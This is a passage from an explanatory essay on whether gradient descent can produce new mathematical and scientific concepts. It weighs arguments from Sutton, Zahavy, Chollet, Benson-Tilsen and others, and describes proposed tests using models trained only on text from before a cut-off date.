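For example, suppose P contains 1,000 symbols, and the same ten-symbol expression occurs in it 20 times. Replacing each occurrence with a one-symbol name leaves 820 symbols. Writing the definition takes ten more, so the gain is 1,000 − 10 − 820 = 170. If the expression had occurred only once, the gain would be −1, and the definition wouldn't be worth adding.

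Definitions can shorten proofs enormously because they can build on one another. The longest proof in Lean's main mathematical library takes about 600 lines, but writing it out in basic terms would take about 10¹⁰⁴. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the time needed to find a new definition grows exponentially with its size. A system that finds small definitions and builds larger ones from them avoids much of this search time, just as the networks trained on staircase functions did by learning one term at a time.

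A search can use this measure to decide immediately whether to keep a concept, but only based on how much it shortens existing mathematics. The measure would not have counted the later use of imaginary numbers in quantum mechanics. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly doubt that an objective can capture everything people value in mathematics.

Several small systems have nevertheless introduced definitions. DreamCoder looks for pieces that its programs share, names them, and uses them in later programs. Fermat proposes definitions and theorems in arithmetic and learns a measure of how interesting they are. Barkeshli and colleagues consider such systems proof that automated discovery is possible in principle. But so far these systems have worked on elementary topics, where people already have a rich set of concepts.

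The criteria leave room for disagreement. Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models rate several systems. All three rated Fermat as proposing new definitions, but for AlphaEvolve one answered yes, one no and one partly. In April 2026 the researchers wrote that there was still no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery by itself outside highly constrained domains. The unit-distance result a month later is a strong candidate, but its new parts are the construction and the argument, not a definition that others have adopted.

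Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions too. It may take years to find out whether a new definition is useful, because other people have to use it. For a quicker test, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a language model only on mathematics from before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. The test would be more practical for homology than for zero, because mathematicians had published a great deal by 1895, when Henri Poincaré proved the corrected version of Euler's formula.

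## What do sceptics say gradient descent lacks?

Sceptics can accept that AI systems have proved new theorems and still argue that something is missing, such as a way to test ideas, the ability to form explanations, or a search through programs. Only some of these gaps concern gradient descent itself. Others concern the data or the task, and gradient descent may help to close them.

### Trying things and keeping the best

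Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the most direct claim in a recorded talk in mid-2026, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He said that discovery is absent from gradient descent, from backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradient in a neural network) and from supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce examples. By discovery he means trying many things, finding out which work and keeping the best, steps he calls variation, evaluation and selective retention. Natural selection and the scientific method go through all three.

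He compares generative AI with the researcher in an old joke, whose work is both novel and good, but never in the same places. A language model's output is good when it follows the training data and novel when random choices lead it elsewhere. The model has no way to identify which novel outputs are valuable, so it loses the good ones along with the bad.

Evaluation makes a large difference. Suppose a model produces a good new idea once in 1,000 attempts. Its first answer has a 0.1% chance of being one. With 5,000 attempts and a verifier that never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. But if the verifier also accepts 1% of the bad ideas, it will pass about 50 of them along with about five good ones, and someone still has to tell them apart. A program that checks proofs is close to the perfect verifier, but a test of whether a definition is interesting is more like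 the faulty one.

Sutton concedes that some AI systems are capable of true discovery. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists his examples, including AlphaZero, AlphaProof (which proves theorems in Lean), the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the programming tool Claude Code. In his view, all of them have a way to evaluate their results, which ordinary generative AI lacks. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a program passes its tests or fails. People can also supply the evaluation, for example by picking the best of several generated pictures.

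The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that Sutton's own examples undermine his verdict on language models, because AlphaProof and Claude Code both contain a language model. Sutton can reply that he limited the claim to models that have only learned from examples, but today's leading language models have also gone through reinforcement learning, so the claim doesn't fully apply to them.

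AlphaFold is an awkward example for Sutton in a different way. It was trained by supervised learning, mainly on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists already knew, yet its predictions for other proteins were new and mostly accurate. The networks that learned modular addition also got new problems right. Learning from examples can produce results that are novel and good if the examples follow a rule that also holds for new cases. Sutton's joke applies better to new concepts, since filling in the rest of an addition table doesn't require stating a new idea.

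### Is the complaint about gradient descent?

Sutton argues that a trained language model has no evaluation, and that backpropagation has almost no variation because the same weights and data always lead to the same update. He grants that the random initial weights are an important form of variation, but they are set only once, and networks then tend to lose their ability to learn new things. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives a little-used unit new random weights.

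Training does include evaluation. The loss measures the network's performance at every step, and the weights store what the network has learned. Gradient descent doesn't try several changes and reject the bad ones, but this is less necessary than it is with mutations, as the earlier comparison showed. The lack of variation matters where the slope is close to zero or points the wrong way.

Reinforcement learning adds the missing variation, and it often does so with gradient descent, which trained the neural networks in AlphaZero and AlphaProof. So Sutton's thesis is mainly about learning from examples. If it were about gradient descent, his own list would refute it, unless he meant only that gradient descent can't do the whole job by itself. (Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities is the separate dispute about pass@k.)

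Sutton also criticises language models for not learning on the job. According to the summary of his position in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, no amount of scaling will fix this without a new architecture. But in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls one part of the problem, catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. A system that worked on a theory for years would probably need to keep learning, but a shorter search can store its discoveries outside the weights, as FunSearch did with its best programs.

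He wants researchers to give AI systems explicit goals so that the systems can evaluate their own ideas. Explicit goals suit proofs and games, but it is less clear what goal would have rewarded Cardano for writing down the square root of a negative number. And the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze did worse when their goal was to get close to the exit.

### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, thinks the missing ability is abduction, the forming of new explanatory hypotheses. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes the term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who illustrated three kinds of inference with a bag of beans:

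- **Deduction:** All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction:** These beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- **Abduction:** All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from the bag.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that science requires.

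His case study is general relativity, the theory Einstein completed in 1915, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. According to Zahavy, induction can't explain how Einstein found it, because almost all the data already agreed with Newton. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that different objects fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. That is about one part in 12 million of the angle Mercury covers in a century, during which it orbits the Sun about 415 times.

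Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that an AI system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have reached a loss near zero, with no gradient to push it toward a new theory of space and time.

Zahavy also rejects the view, championed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of compression, in which a scientist looks for the shortest description of the observations. He expects that a system looking for short descriptions might have added the planet Vulcan to Newton's theory, since one more planet is a smaller change than a new geometry. General relativity looks simple now, but Einstein abandoned equations while developing it, and the work became more complicated before it became simpler.

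Deduction can't supply the starting assumptions either, though Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from them. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann drew up requirements for the theory, including that it agree with Newton's when gravity is weak and nothing moves fast. They came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations failed this requirement, a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy suggests that current systems could in principle find such a mistake by testing different sets of assumptions.

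Zahavy thinks they couldn't have found the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor, all at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. In Zahavy's account, he reached this idea by imagining what the person would experience, not by working with words or equations.

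Zahavy therefore proposes combining language models with world models, which simulate a physical environment. A system could cut the lift's cable in the simulation and observe what happens. He argues that an ordinary video generator isn't enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos.

### Was there really no slope toward relativity?

Zahavy's point about the data is weaker than it looks. The error in Mercury's orbit was tiny compared with the planet's motion, but astronomers could measure it to within a few arcseconds. A loss that compared each error with the precision of the measurement would not have been near zero, though it still wouldn't have shown which part of the theory to change. Adding a planet was also sensible, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unknown planet caused the irregularities in Uranus's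 orbit.

A better clue was that Newton's theory of gravity contradicted special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could spot such a contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he argues that finding it is different from knowing how to fix it.

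Newton's theory also contained an unexplained coincidence. An object's mass determines both how hard gravity pulls on it and how strongly it resists being moved, and the theory doesn't explain why these match. The equivalence principle removes the coincidence. A search that scored theories higher for having fewer coincidences would have favoured the principle even before Einstein knew what equations it would lead to. So compression might explain more than Zahavy allows, if we apply it to a theory's assumptions as well as to the data.

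General relativity is also an unusually favourable case for his argument. Max Planck, by contrast, introduced quanta of energy in 1900 while trying to account for measurements of the light from hot objects, which existing formulas didn't fit.

Zahavy describes a test of abductive reasoning that AI systems have since done very well on. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. He writes that the examples are too few for statistical induction. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, has verified a score of 98% on their first version. Zahavy would reply that the puzzles involve no imagined physical experience, but that would narrow his claim from abduction in general to one source of hypotheses. His paper reports no experiment in which a model tried to make such a jump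 and failed.

Engineers also use gradient descent to train the world models he proposes. If he is right, language models need different data and a place to experiment, not a different training method. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences. He suggests that in mathematics, abstract structures could take the place of the physical world, and AI systems can already experiment with those by calculating.

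### New concepts or new combinations?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who took the sceptical side in the debate about the pace of AI, thinks AI researchers don't yet have most of the many ideas about how to learn that are needed to build a mind that creates its own concepts. Evolution found such ideas by varying many aspects of the brain's design at once. It also had very rich feedback, because each design had to grow into a working mind over a lifetime.

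He sees little evidence that current methods are enough. Language models need much more data than people do and perform poorly on truly new tasks. A person who knew everything a language model knows could do far more with that knowledge. He thinks the models mostly acquire partial concepts that are already in the data, and that more training of the same kind would add more of them.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he also answers people who see no obstacle to progress. He writes that bridges don't stand merely because nothing stops them; someone has to work out how to build them. He also argues that one successful version of an idea doesn't bring all the benefits of that idea. For example, AlphaZero learns by self-play, as children do, but children's play is much richer than a program's games against a copy of itself.

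Sceptics also argue that models may look more capable than they are, because training targets the same performances that impress us. Developers train models on short tasks with clear measures of success, which are also the easiest tasks for people to check. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it is hard to test because any specific task that a sceptic names can become the next training target.

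Tsvi named some results that would surprise him. One is a system that independently produces many mathematical concepts as interesting as those mathematicians produce. Another is a model that performs as well as current ones after training on 1/300 of the data. He later said that some limited concept formation by AI was plausible, especially where feedback is quick.

Even a spectacular proof doesn't meet Tsvi's standard on its own. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, report that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Two Lean organisations certified that it proved the right statement, but mathematicians still had to work out which of its ideas mattered. Tsvi distinguishes between the "algebraic" parts of a problem, where the necessary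 concepts are available, and the parts that require new ones. He is unsure how much of mathematics falls into each group, so he can't easily say in advance which theorem would prove him wrong.

The commenter Raemon replied that creativity is mostly combining existing concepts. On this view, very intelligent people have better building blocks and search more efficiently for useful combinations. Current models lack persistence and the habit of noticing when they are on the wrong track, and Raemon expects varied training to improve both.

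Recombination can make the search much shorter. With 1,000 concepts there are about 500,000 pairs but 41 billion combinations of four. If the right combination consists of two pairs that are each useful on their own, a system can find and name each pair, then combine the two new concepts. That takes at most about 1.5 million tests instead of 41 billion. This advantage disappears if the system can't recognise the useful pairs, as with parities that have no staircase. With recombination, Tsvi's problem therefore becomes how to recognise a good intermediate concept.

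Another commenter thought AI systems could become extremely powerful without inventing concepts, because people rarely introduce important new ones and much can be done with existing ones. This may be true, but whether AI systems can invent concepts is a separate question, since a system could transform the economy using only textbook ideas and still be unable to invent the concept of zero.

Abram Demski, Tsvi's opponent in the debate, considers how far a model could get starting from what people already know. He calls everything that follows logically from this knowledge its "deductive closure". The "inductive closure" also includes whatever a learner could generalise from the knowledge, whatever follows from those generalisations, and so on. He suggests future training methods could move models toward these limits.

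The closures contain too much. The definition of a group uses only words that mathematicians had long before they defined groups, but so do countless useless definitions. Hadari and Koberda distinguish concepts that are logically possible from those that a particular community could reach with its abilities and within a given time. Abram's argument shows at most that a concept is logically possible, not that a model could reach it with the abilities and time it has.

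Abram answers the complaint about data more directly by pointing to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. With changes to the architecture and repeated passes through the text, some models reached about the level of GPT-2. This suggests that gradient descent doesn't inherently need enormous amounts of data. But GPT-2 was far from inventing concepts, so the result doesn't address Tsvi's main doubt.

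### Curves and programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a more technical objection. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to its training data. Such a curve can fill the gaps between examples but is unreliable far from them. Chollet argues that many concepts are more like short computer programs. A one-line program can compute the parity of a string of any length, whereas the networks described earlier had trouble with parities of a few dozen bits.

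He therefore wants AI systems to search through programs. A short program that fits a few examples is often right, because few short programs would fit them by chance. This could explain how people learn a rule from two or three cases.

Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many possible programs. If each step can be one of 30 instructions, there are 24 million programs with five steps and about 590 trillion with ten. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow each step to three likely instructions without excluding the right one, only 59,049 ten-step programs would be left. In this design, gradient descent trains the network to suggest likely instructions, and the search finds the program.

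Mike Knoop, Chollet's partner in ARC Prize, said in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* that scale was not enough and that new ideas were needed. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time. He added that transformers can in principle represent long chains of exact reasoning, but that the right learning algorithm was missing. The results on parity support this distinction, since a small network can compute a parity that it can't learn by gradient descent.

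GPT-4o solved about 5% of the ARC puzzles, although it was far larger than earlier models that had solved none. In December 2024 o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing time. Chollet called this a breakthrough. He interpreted o3 as searching through chains of thought that describe how to solve a puzzle, which he saw as programs written in ordinary language.

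If his interpretation is right, the result partly supports both sides. Chollet was right about the limits of a single pass through the network, and right that training larger models on more text was not enough. But he was too pessimistic about what gradient descent could train. It produced a model that could do something like program search in its chain of thought, so nobody had to build a separate search by hand.

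### Models that have read only old books

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by removing a concept from a model's training data and seeing whether the model reinvents it. Tsvi suggested doing this with angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation an object has. Researchers would train the model on text that never mentions angular momentum or anything related to it, then give the model some examples and ask it questions about the concept.

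Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, expected a good reasoning model to pass by detecting that the same combination of position and momentum kept appearing across several suitable problems. Tsvi replied that this would not surprise him much, and that his example had been confused. The modern formula for angular momentum uses the cross product, a way of multiplying two arrows in space, but physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone stated the cross product explicitly. If the researchers leave the cross product in, they give away part of the answer, but if they remove everything related, they may leave too little physics to work with. Tsvi concluded that most concepts are spread out over a long history in this way.

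Training a model only on text from before a cut-off date avoids having to decide which ideas to remove. Barkeshli and colleagues proposed this for mathematics, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model with only the knowledge of Einstein's time could arrive at general relativity. Zahavy argues from history that it could not, but he did not train such a model.

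Several groups have trained models on old texts. In 2025 researchers released Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, mainly as a tool for historians. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations from the experiments that led to modern physics. He reported in 2026 that the model was too small to reason well, though its answers sometimes included the claim that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

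These statements are intriguing but fall well short of a discovery. Someone who knew the later physics chose the observations, and in Gowers's terms that choice is a valuable hint. Parts of the ideas were also already in print. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann had divided energy into small equal amounts to make a calculation easier. A model that produces many sentences will produce some that resemble later physics. Only a modern reader can pick them out, and Sutton would say that the reader did the evaluation.

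Also in 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. When they showed it examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, it could write some very simple new programs. It could learn an unfamiliar notation from examples, as Zeng and colleagues' models did with zero, but this doesn't show that it could have invented programming.

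Its developers also found that later knowledge had leaked into the data. An earlier version could answer questions about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Knowledge can also leak in after the main training, if researchers use a modern language model to grade the old one's answers or teach it to hold a conversation. One sentence about curved space could ruin a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, and that sentence would be hard to find among billions.

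Leaks make a success hard to trust, but a failure is hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a leading model today, so a model trained only on that text might be too weak to find a concept that gradient descent could otherwise reach. A fairer test would try one such model on many discoveries, including easy ones. If it made only the easy ones, researchers could at least see where its ability ended.

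Hadari and Koberda propose building artificial communities of mathematicians that start with different concepts, abilities and standards, then comparing what the communities develop. This experiment would not depend on old texts. If a concept such as zero or a group appeared in nearly all the communities, it would be robust, in the sense that many routes lead to it. If it appeared in only a few, its discovery by people may have depended on luck. The communities could not consist of models trained on human mathematics, because those models would already have the concepts.
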